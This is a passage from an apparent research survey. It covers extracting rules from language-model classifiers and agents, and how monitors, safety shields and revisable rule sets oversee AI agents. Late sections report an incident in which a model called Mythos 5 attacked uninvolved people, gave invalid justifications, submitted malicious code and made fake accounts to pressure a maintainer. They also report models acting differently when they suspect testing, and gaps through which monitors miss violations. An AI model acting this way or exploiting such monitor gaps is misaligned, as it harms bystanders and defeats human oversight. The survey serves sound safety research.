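1. Run the classifier on a text and record its internal activations at each token, in layers 14 to 23.
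2. Translate the activations at each point into the three vocabulary words they most strongly favour. A tool called the Jacobian lens does this by estimating how activations in that layer affect the model's output.
3. Turn each word into a yes-no variable, which is "yes" if the word comes up anywhere in the text. Discard words that name the answer, such as "spam".
4. Rank the variables by how much their rate of "yes" differs between the texts the classifier puts in one class and those it puts in the other. Keep the top K.
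5. Fit a scorecard, which adds up a weight for every "yes" and chooses the class according to whether the total is above zero.

In the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", for example, the word "amazing" appears at "soooo" and counts towards a positive verdict, but "bad" and "worse" outweigh it. A scorecard is a single oblique test with two leaves, so the number of variables measures its size better than the number of leaves.

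Gao and colleagues measured fidelity over a grid, varying the number of variables in one direction and the last layer they read in the other. With all ten layers, the scorecards agreed with the classifier on unseen texts as follows:

| Task | 1 variable | 4 variables | 16 variables | 64 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Formality | 83.3% | 92.3% | 95.3% | 96.5% |
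| Toxicity | 77.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| Film reviews | 76.0% | 81.7% | 89.5% | 91.8% |
| Sentiment | 69.8% | 79.5% | 84.3% | 87.3% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 82.8% |
| Average | 76.7% | 85.0% | 88.8% | 91.3% |

Going from one variable to 16 removes about half of the disagreements, and going from 16 to 64 removes only about a fifth of the rest. The extra variables help most with sarcasm, while a single word is almost enough to tell whether a message is spam. Rules with at most five conditions joined by "and" and "or" averaged 86%, close to the 16-variable scorecards, and are easier to read. Scorecards built from 16 words that occur in the texts averaged only 72%.

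The choice of layer matters much less. With 16 variables, moving the last layer from 14 to 23 changes fidelity by at most 4.8 points in any task. For toxicity, layer 14 alone gives 89.0% fidelity and all ten layers give 90.5%. At layer 14, reading the answer directly from the place where it will appear matches the classifier's final decision only 56% of the time, so the decision has apparently not yet formed there, although the evidence the rules use is already available.

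The rules predict the classifiers' mistakes less well than their correct decisions, and an auditor is more interested in the mistakes. On the 281 test texts that the classifiers got wrong, the 16-variable rules matched only 66% of their decisions. When Gao and colleagues refitted the weights to the correct answers instead of the classifiers' decisions, average fidelity fell only from 88.8% to 88.7%. Much of the agreement seems to arise because the rules and the classifiers are both usually right.

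The variables are also less readable than their names suggest. In one text, "hate" came up at the words "dark" and "shameless", and on average the word a variable was named after was present in only about 10% of the cases where the variable was "yes". Computing the variables therefore requires running the classifier. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues trained a model with 33 million parameters to predict the 16 variables from the text alone. With these predictions, the same scorecards agreed with the classifiers 91.1% of the time, more often than when they used the true values, although the small model got all 16 right in only 18% of texts. Most of its errors moved the score towards the classifier's verdict, so agreement rose even though the predictions were a less accurate record of the classifier's internal evidence.

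Judging harm is a less clear-cut task than spotting spam. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, extracted rules from Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, two language models that label text as harmful or harmless. Another language model first proposes concepts for and against each verdict. A filter then keeps the concepts that fit the words with the most influence on the judge. One judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. The method attributed this to "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context". It then merges similar concepts from many texts into general rules. The rules agreed with the judges to very different degrees:

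| Dataset | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98% | 97% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 97% |
| AgentHarm | 88% | 93% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 70% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 57% |
| XSTest | 74% | 60% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 73% |

The top two rows are the least informative because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so a rule that always answered "harmful" would probably do about as well. XSTest mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so the judge has to tell them apart, and the rules for LlamaGuard do little better than chance there. An older method that builds trees from single words agreed with LlamaGuard slightly more often on XSTest (63%), but its very low score on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms suggests it gave nearly every prompt the same verdict.

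Gajcin and colleagues also asked 18 people from their organisation to predict a judge's verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. Those who had seen the concept rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who had seen the word-based explanations. The difference was not significant, and the researchers acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

Nobody knows how large a rule would have to be to describe these judges exactly. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, avoided this problem by training known decision trees into 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters. Each tree made a yes-no decision from some of ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. A stronger language model saw ten decisions and wrote down a rule, and another model used that rule to predict further decisions. For models with no training in explaining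 themselves, accuracy fell steeply with the depth of the hidden tree:

| Depth | Leaves | Accuracy | Accuracy with the best internal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 94% | 97% |
| 2 | 4 | 84% | 90% |
| 3 | 8 | 65% | 71% |
| 4 | 16 | 57% | 61% |

The internal tool estimates how much each field contributed to a decision. Part of the decline comes from the fixed number of examples, since ten decisions can't reach all 16 leaves of the deepest trees. Still, these trees are tiny compared with the extracted game policies, and the fields were already defined.

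### Summaries of strategy

An agent that works through many steps leaves a transcript, and researchers can look for patterns across many of them. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, did this for a security-testing agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. They recorded 20 runs of up to 20 steps on each of 12 practice machines. Raw commands and replies vary too much from run to run to compare directly, so a language model first simplifies them in three stages:

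1. It reads the runs together and proposes categories. An action category describes what the agent did, and a reply category describes how useful the reply was and what it concerned.
2. It merges categories that mean the same thing.
3. It goes through each run again and assigns every step a pair of categories, one for the action and one for the reply.

The Alergia algorithm then arranges the simplified runs in a tree and merges points after which the runs continue in statistically similar ways. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states joined by arrows labelled with probabilities. A reader can see where the agent usually starts, where it gets stuck in loops and which steps tend to come before success.

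The chains for two of the machines had 57 and 41 states, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cut each to seven for explanation. They reduced the 57-state chain to the shortest routes to success. In the 41-state chain, they kept the most probable transitions and merged states that formed loops, but the merging hid a step that was important for success. The full chains are also rough estimates, because 20 runs of at most 20 steps give no more than 400 steps, or about seven for each of the 57 states.

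*ATLAS* includes no fidelity score, but it does test whether the chains are useful. A 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts on its own and in 23 of 60 when given one suggested step at a time from the chain, so the chains evidently contain useful information about the task. The test does not measure how well the chains predict the original agent, and the smaller model still had to turn each suggestion into a working command.

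Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured prediction in *Automata from Agent Traces*, using 12 public collections of transcripts from agents that do work such as writing software, browsing the web and serving customers. They reduced each message to an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and built machines with one state for each activity plus a starting state. The machines had between 7 and 43 states. Their size depends only on the number of distinct activities in the transcripts, so a more capable agent that used the same tools in cleverer ways would get a machine of the same size.

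Other algorithms produced models of very different sizes from the same transcripts. For a web-browsing agent, Alergia's model had 149 states, while the one from Cho and colleagues' method had 25. For a programming agent, RPNI's model had 59,510 states when the algorithm reached its time limit, compared with 25 for Cho and colleagues' method.

The machines allowed at least 99.7% of the steps in new transcripts. This is a lenient test, because a state can allow many next activities. Cho and colleagues also gave the machine's probabilities to a small language model and asked it to predict the next activity. The model was right 46% of the time for customer service at a telecoms company, 71% for a programming agent and 81% for web browsing. It was always right only on a synthetic dataset. Even a correct prediction omits most of the action's details, since "edit" doesn't specify which file the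 agent will change or how.

These machines also keep no history beyond the agent's last activity, so an agent that has read a warning and one that hasn't are in the same state if both have just run a search. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) fits Markov chains to transcripts to estimate how reliable agents are, and includes statistical checks that show when such a simplification fails.

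### Copies of a whole policy

The only complete copy of a language-model agent's policy found so far comes from a small game. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), agents choose names from a fixed list based on a memory of earlier play. The paper tabulates the probability the model gives each name in every possible memory state. A simulated agent then samples its choices from the table, so the language model no longer has to run.

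This works because the game is closed. If an agent remembers both players' choices in the last five rounds, two names give 2^10 = 1,024 memory states, but ten names give ten billion. The table is also specific to its wording, because replacing one name on the list can change the model's probabilities. It is an exact copy, but it doesn't compress anything into rules.

A shortcut is to ask the agent for its rules, which works if its explanations are accurate. Asking for an explanation raised prediction accuracy from 73% to 82% when Zhong and colleagues trained their models to explain the hidden tree truthfully, and lowered it from 75% to 73% when they trained the models to give a false explanation.

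An agent can also state a rule and then fail to follow it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examines poker agents whose decisions can be checked against a reference. The agents almost always carried out the decision they announced, with mismatch rates of 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. But in about a third of the Haiku errors that the researchers could interpret, and 8% of the DeepSeek-Reasoner ones, the agent had estimated the inputs correctly and then drawn a conclusion that contradicted its own stated rule. A list of the rules an agent states therefore doesn't fully reproduce its policy.

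No decision tree, rule list or program that copies the whole policy of a current frontier agent has turned up, although unpublished attempts may exist. These are the main extractions found:

| Source | Model | What it extracts | Size | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Narrow rules | 16 variables | 75–98% of decisions |
| Gajcin and colleagues | Granite Guardian, LlamaGuard | Narrow rules | No rule count in the main results | 57–98% of verdicts |
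| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Strategy summary | 41 and 57 states in two examples | No score |
| Cho and colleagues | Various agents | Strategy summary | 7–43 states | 46–100% of next activities |
| *Indirect tipping* | Agents in a naming game | Policy copy | One entry per memory state | Exact |

The small sizes are not evidence that language-model agents have simple policies. A scorecard can be short because it covers one decision, and a state machine can be small because its categories leave out the content of each action.

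### Do larger models need more rules?

Gao and colleagues provide the only comparison of extracted rules across model sizes that has turned up. They fitted 16-variable scorecards to three sizes of Qwen3.5:

| Task | 0.8 billion parameters | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 84.3% | 82.2% | 78.0% |
| Formality | 95.3% | 94.2% | 92.2% |
| Film reviews | 89.5% | 91.5% | 88.5% |
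| Toxicity | 90.5% | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| Average | 89.9% | 89.3% | 87.7% |

Average fidelity falls by about two points as model size grows fivefold, which would be consistent with larger models needing slightly longer rules. But most of the fall comes from sentiment, and fidelity rises on toxicity. All three models are also small, and size is only a proxy for capability. A better test would measure how many variables each model needs to reach the same fidelity.

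The state machines can't settle the matter. Cho and colleagues built one machine from the customer-service transcripts of four language models, and it allowed every step that all four models took. The researchers conclude that the tools and the task shape the machine's structure more than the model does.

One result from the GPT-2 family suggests that larger models are not always harder to summarise. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) studied how a steering signal passes through a model's layers. A steering signal is a small push to the model's internal activations, for example in the direction that separates toxic from harmless text. They added the push at one layer at a time and measured how much it changed the final score for the concept being steered, which gave a curve of the output's sensitivity to a push at each layer.

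They then tried to predict the curve with a much simpler model. If δ is the change in activations at one layer, the change at the next layer is approximately Aδ, where A is a table of weights that stays fixed for a given prompt. Nettasinghe and Joseph kept only 32 dimensions of this change, whereas GPT-2-large has 1,280 activations at each position. Multiplying the tables for successive layers predicts how a push affects the final score.

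The rank correlation between the predicted and measured curves, averaged over ten tasks, was 0.77 for GPT-2, 0.81 for GPT-2-medium and 0.995 for GPT-2-large, where 1 means that both curves put the layers in the same order of sensitivity. The improvement varied across tasks. The correlations are also less directly comparable because GPT-2 has 12 layers and GPT-2-large has 36.

This linear model predicts how one score would shift under small pushes around one prompt, with the activations at all earlier positions held fixed. It does not predict what the language model will write, and it is far from a copy of a policy. Each new prompt needs new tables, which for GPT-2-large contain about 37,000 numbers in total. Nettasinghe and Joseph describe the linear model as deliberately local. A policy can behave simply around each state and still be enormous, as in Dong and colleagues' one-variable task.

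## Monitors: whether readable checks can keep pace

If nobody can extract a readable copy of a frontier agent's whole policy, it may seem that nobody can monitor such an agent with readable rules either. A monitor is a procedure that watches an agent and flags or blocks behaviour that breaks a stated condition. The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. People can check a monitor by reading it only if it is small.
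2. A monitor is reliable only if it is faithful to the agent it watches.
3. The size needed for fidelity grows as tasks gain variables and agents gain capability.
4. Therefore, as tasks and agents advance, readable monitors stop being reliable.

The conclusion that readers cannot keep up with more capable agents follows only if the trees keep growing without limit. If the smallest faithful tree levelled off at 30 leaves, readers could keep up with any agent. The evidence on growth is mixed. Some policies over many variables fit in a small tree while others need a huge one, and no controlled test has shown whether stronger agents need larger trees. The claim that a monitor must be faithful to the agent is much easier to attack than the claim that growth has no limit.

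### A check is not a copy

Suppose an airline's agent answers questions, changes bookings and cancels tickets. A copy of its policy would have to cover every conversation a customer might start. But a program that stops the agent from refunding a flight that has already left needs only one comparison, between the departure time and the current time, whenever the agent calls the cancellation tool.

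*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) points out that customer-service agents in the τ²-Bench test can cancel flights that have already flown, because the rule against it appears only in their written instructions and no program enforces it. Replacing GPT-4o with the more capable GPT-5 lowered the share of runs that broke a requirement from 52% to 20%. The requirements stayed the same, and so would any program that enforced them, because a flight's departure time does not depend on which model tries to cancel it.

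Hong and colleagues examined the rules for three agents that handle customer service, a car's voice controls and medical records. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Simple checks, such as validating the details of a tool call or showing the user a fixed confirmation message, were enough for 88 of those 93. When the requirements appeared only in the instructions, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. The checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn from a blocked action what went wrong and try a permitted alternative.

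The 74% estimate is for agents with narrow jobs. The benchmark for medical records had no safety rules, so Hong and colleagues had language models write them. An agent with more tools will need more checks. But each tool call triggers only the checks for that tool, so a single decision can stay easy to follow even when the full list is long.

A check can also be larger than a policy. The policy "always brake" is a tree with one leaf, and a car that follows it will rarely run into the car ahead. But a monitor that permits every safe action and blocks every unsafe one has to represent exactly in which situations braking, accelerating and changing lanes are safe.

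Designers can make such a monitor smaller by making it cautious. "Block acceleration within 50 metres of another car" takes one test, and its errors only slow the car down, provided that 50 metres is always enough. A copy of a policy can't be simplified this way, because it has no type of error that is always safe. However, caution may sacrifice more performance as agents become more capable, because a skilled driver could have used many of the gaps that a crude rule forbids.

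### Safety restrictions that people can read

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measures how large an exact monitor becomes. The monitor is a shield, a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. A shield is usually a long table of the permitted actions for every state. To build one, a program needs a model of the task, including the probability of every transition. For each state and action, it calculates the risk of a later accident if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. If every action exceeds it, the shield permits only the least risky one.

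Rieder and colleagues explain the shield at three levels:

1. One tree sorts states into safe (every action is permitted), critical (some are), dangerous (all are too risky) and unsafe (the accident has already happened).
2. For each critical or dangerous leaf, a further tree gives the permitted actions.
3. For a blocked action, a diagram traces how it could lead to an accident.

In one frozen-lake task, the threshold is 7.5%. The shield blocks a step north from one cell, and the diagram shows sequences of moves and slips that together have an 8% chance of ending in a hole.

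Their highway task requires a car to keep 20 metres from other vehicles. These are the sizes of the table and the trees:

| Version | Entries in table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in first-level tree | Average nodes in second-level trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
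| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |

(For the last version, their appendix gives slightly different figures, just under 70 nodes for the first level and an average of 36 for the second.)

Harder tasks need larger monitors here. Adding a third lane at fixed speed makes the single tree 2.6 times as large, and adding variable speed on two lanes makes it 16 times as large. The hardest version, which combines both changes, needs 555 nodes. It would need about 290 if the two effects were independent, so speed and lane position presumably interact. Such interactions matter more than the number of states. On frozen lakes with few holes, the trees stayed small even on a 50 by 50 grid, but they grew when holes covered a fifth of the grid and lay close together.

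The agent's capability does not affect the shield's size, because the program builds the shield from the task and the safety condition alone. A better driver gets the same 555 nodes as a beginner. This holds at least where someone can write down a model of the task, but nobody has such a model for an agent that works on the open internet.

Splitting the shield into two levels makes a single case easier to understand but doesn't necessarily make the whole shield smaller. In the hardest version, a person checking one blocked action faces about 102 nodes instead of 555. On two lanes with variable speed, the first tree has nine nodes. If three of its five leaves have second-level trees averaging 33 nodes, the full set has 108 nodes, almost as many as the single tree's 113.

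A tree's size also depends on which quantities it can test. These trees test hand-made ones, such as the distance that would remain if the car braked now. Rieder and colleagues say that adding one more quantity, for a few special cases of changing lanes, would drastically shrink the largest first-level tree. They measure explainability by the number of nodes and leave a user study for later, so they have not tested whether people understand any of the trees. The largest first-level tree has 57 nodes, of which 29 are leaves, well above the 11 leaves that people have handled in reading tests.

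### Reading part of a large tree

Perhaps a monitor can be large as long as its important parts are small. Farooq and Iqbal leave their full drone trees, with about 1,800 tests each, to software. For auditing, they describe extracts of 8 to 15 nodes, found by tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. People can easily follow extracts of this size.

The extracts are also a tiny part of the tree. A complete subtree of 15 nodes has eight leaves, while the full tree has about 1,801. If the tree is balanced, a path from top to bottom takes about 11 tests, so an extract that starts at the top has room for little more than one path. Farooq and Iqbal don't report how many extracts an auditor would need to cover every leaf where a collision is likely. If 5% of the leaves were like this, there would be about 90 to cover.

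A short subtree also inherits the errors of the full tree. If the tree predicts "stay" where the network would move forward, the subtree does too, and its clarity makes the mistake more convincing. An auditor can miss dangerous states altogether, because they use the tree to identify which leaves look prone to collision. If the network would steer into another drone but the tree predicts it will turn away, the auditor has no reason to extract that leaf.

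The leaves that matter for safety may also be less faithful than most. The trees chose the network's action in 97.9% of held-out states, but Farooq and Iqbal report an average leaf purity of 94%, where purity is the share of a leaf's states in which the network takes the leaf's action. If that average counts every leaf equally, rarely used leaves match the network less well than frequently used ones. Near-collisions are presumably rare for well-trained drones, so the leaves that cover them may be among the less faithful. The 20,000 held-out states provide only about 11 per leaf, too few to judge any single leaf.

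Reading parts of the tree can still be informative. When the drones failed a requirement to take on different roles, Farooq and Iqbal looked at the relevant parts of the trees to find out why. The most common tests in those parts concerned the distance to the nearest target (27%) and the number of drones in range (18%), and none referred to an assigned role. The researchers concluded that the drones specialise when an opportunity arises rather than by plan. But the absence of roles could be due to the features the trees were able to test as much as to the network itself.

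A monitor that knows every drone's position could prevent collisions without the tree. It could block any move into a cell that another drone occupies or could enter in the same step. The length of that rule doesn't depend on the number of drones or the network. It would delay some drones that would have passed each other safely, and a full version would also need a safe fallback for a drone that has nowhere to go.

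### Conditions without a short test

The airline and drone checks are short because a departure time and a position are easy to observe. The rule "the agent does not deceive anyone" has no comparable test. Deception depends on what the agent believes and what it is trying to make someone else believe, and neither appears in a log of its actions. A program can catch special cases, such as an agent that reports passing tests it never ran, but it would miss a false statement that matches the log or a true one chosen to mislead.

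In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, the model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A monitor could look for that contradiction by asking the question and comparing the answer with the action. But it could not use a short rule to tell whether the justification was a lie, a convenient belief or a plain error.

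The requirements that Hong and colleagues could not turn into code concern tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, one rule forbids the airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, so someone has to judge what counts as asking. A programmer could block compensation until the customer's message is exactly the word "compensation", which is easy to enforce but would turn away nearly everyone with a fair claim.

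Sometimes the people who set a condition haven't decided what it means. Hong and colleagues found a benchmark for sales agents with two almost identical questions about whether a potential customer was "qualified". The agent was expected to refuse one on privacy grounds and answer the other. A rule that treats equivalent questions alike can't produce both expected responses, however long it is.

An agent may also break a condition in a way the rules don't mention. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. A list of forbidden hacking techniques might well omit fake accounts. More capable agents will presumably find more such routes. The pessimistic argument then applies in a different form, because the monitor would have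 to grow to cover those routes even though it doesn't copy the agent.

One remedy is to list what the agent may do and block everything else. The rule "Connect only to these five addresses" would have stopped the fake accounts without anyone having to foresee them. This works for agents with narrow jobs, but an agent that needs the open internet can't work under so short a list. The rules in real benchmarks reflect this. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that five of the 25 for specialised agents stated checkable rules that applied to all of the agent's tasks, while none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did.

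Permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but not to email the file's contents to a stranger. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs of tools and 1,140 sets of three, so listing every dangerous combination soon becomes impractical. If rules can refer to labels on everything that comes from a confidential file, a single rule can stop labelled data from leaving by any route. Keeping the labels accurate takes more engineering, especially after a language model has paraphrased the file. Only five of the 93 enforceable requirements needed this kind of tracking or rules about the order of actions, but those agents had narrow jobs.

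Rules extracted from an agent's behaviour in tests, rather than written from a condition, may also fail to describe what it does later, because a model that suspects it is being tested may act differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this suspicion shaping a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2.

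### Revising the rules as failures appear

If nobody can foresee every way of breaking a condition, the rules have to change after deployment. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, built a system that does this for language-model agents:

1. A small language model, the parser, turns each action into a record with fixed fields such as the data involved, the recipient and the authorization. Each field takes its value from a fixed list.
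2. Rules test these fields. One might refuse an action if the data are confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation. If no rule applies, the rule set gives no verdict.
3. After each batch of actions, the system receives the correct verdict for some of them. A stronger language model then proposes up to 30 revisions, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
4. An ordinary program rejects any revision in which two rules could give opposite verdicts on the same record. It scores the rest by how many failures they repair and how many correct verdicts they spoil.
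5. A new rule takes effect only when enough past cases support it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on recorded agent behaviour from three benchmarks. By the last round, its rules classified 80% to 89% of new actions. On a mixture of all three benchmarks, they reached an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean no missed violations and no false alarms. The best alternative, in which a language model applies a growing set of written notes, scored 0.80. Both scores cover only the actions that VEPA's rules classified, which may favour VEPA. But when a language model judged the rest, the combined system also beat the alternatives on the full set.

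It is less clear whether the rule set stays small. The archive of rules that pass the program's checks grows steadily throughout the experiment. The set of rules in force grows more slowly and ends up much smaller, because many rules never get enough support. Revisions can merge or delete rules, but neither of the two scores in step 4 rewards a short rule set. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't test whether people could read the resulting rules.

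The evidence requirement gives a rough estimate of how many rules the system could learn. A rule with no counterexamples needs 13 supporting cases before it takes effect. One counterexample raises this to about 32, and two raise it to about 51. The three benchmarks contain 3,293 actions, and the system learns the correct verdict for half of them. If every rule covered different cases, those verdicts would support about 126 rules. Rules with the same verdict may overlap, so the real number could be higher, but the order of magnitude is plausible. A person could read 126 short rules in an afternoon, but could not reread them all after every revision.

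The main drawback of revising a rule is the delay. With half of all verdicts revealed, a rule needs about 26 matching actions to gather 13 supporting cases. If people reviewed only 5% of actions, it would need about 260. That delay may be acceptable for a common nuisance, but not for a rare, irreversible harm. Requiring only 13 cases is also lenient, because a rule with no errors in 13 cases has only about an even chance of having a true error rate below 5%. Under the same assumptions, being 95% sure would take 58 cases. Nguyen and colleagues note that even this reasoning is optimistic, because some of the supporting cases may be the ones that inspired the rule.

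Revisions can also break things that worked. Nguyen and colleagues took the cases that every method had decided correctly before adapting. After adapting, VEPA got 3.8% of them wrong, while the other methods got between 6.6% and 12.7% wrong. VEPA keeps this rate down in large part by using software to check for conflicts between rules. With 50 rules that allow actions and 50 that refuse them, 2,500 pairs might conflict, too many for a person to check easily but not for a program. Removing this check lowered the F1 score by 0.13, more than removing any other part of the system that they tested.

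VEPA's fixed vocabulary limits which failures it can learn from. It can learn from a new attack that shows up as a new combination of known fields, such as an unauthorised request for confidential data through an unfamiliar tool. If the attack depends on something that no field records, no revision can describe it until someone extends the fields. The parser is another weak point, because a misleading message could cause it to record a stranger as a colleague, even though the rules always give the same verdict on the same record. The recorded agents also couldn't react to the rules, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a live agent would find a way round them.

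### What a person can confirm

Three kinds of monitor are now available for an agent like the airline's. They differ in what a person can establish without taking someone's word for it:

| Monitor | What a person can confirm | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rules short enough to read | What each rule blocks, and which cases no rule covers | That the system records the facts correctly |
| Rules that only software can check | Which property the software checked, and the result | The model of the task, the translation of the rules, and the software |
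| A second AI model | Its verdict and stated reasons in each case, and its error rate on known cases | Its verdict in the next case |

Only the readable rules let a person notice an omission. Someone who knows the airline business might see that the rules cover cancellations but not name changes, even though no one asked about names. A program that checks 1,800 tests can be used to answer only the questions people think to ask. Farooq and Iqbal asked 18 such questions about the drones, and their check would have missed any danger those questions didn't describe.

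Software can rule out a stated danger across millions of situations, which no reader could do, but it has to repeat the work when the agent changes. Farooq and Iqbal's check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven, and a retrained network would need new trees as well as a new check. A proof about extracted trees also applies to the network only where the trees and the network agree, whereas a check that blocks actions directly doesn't need that agreement.

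A second model can judge conditions that have no short test, such as whether a message is misleading. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. Unlike a fixed rule, a second model can also improve along with the agents it watches. But a person can confirm its reliability only by sampling. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one violation in 1,000, a tester would need it to catch every one of about 3,000 known violations, and the result would hold only for violations like those in the sample. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

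In practice, the three can be combined. Both Nguyen and colleagues and Hong and colleagues favour enforcing whatever they can with fixed rules and leaving the rest to a model. How much is left depends on the job. Hong and colleagues found that 1 of the 18 requirements they examined for the car's voice assistant could not be enforced with fixed rules, compared with 9 of 51 for customer service and 23 of 57 for medical records.
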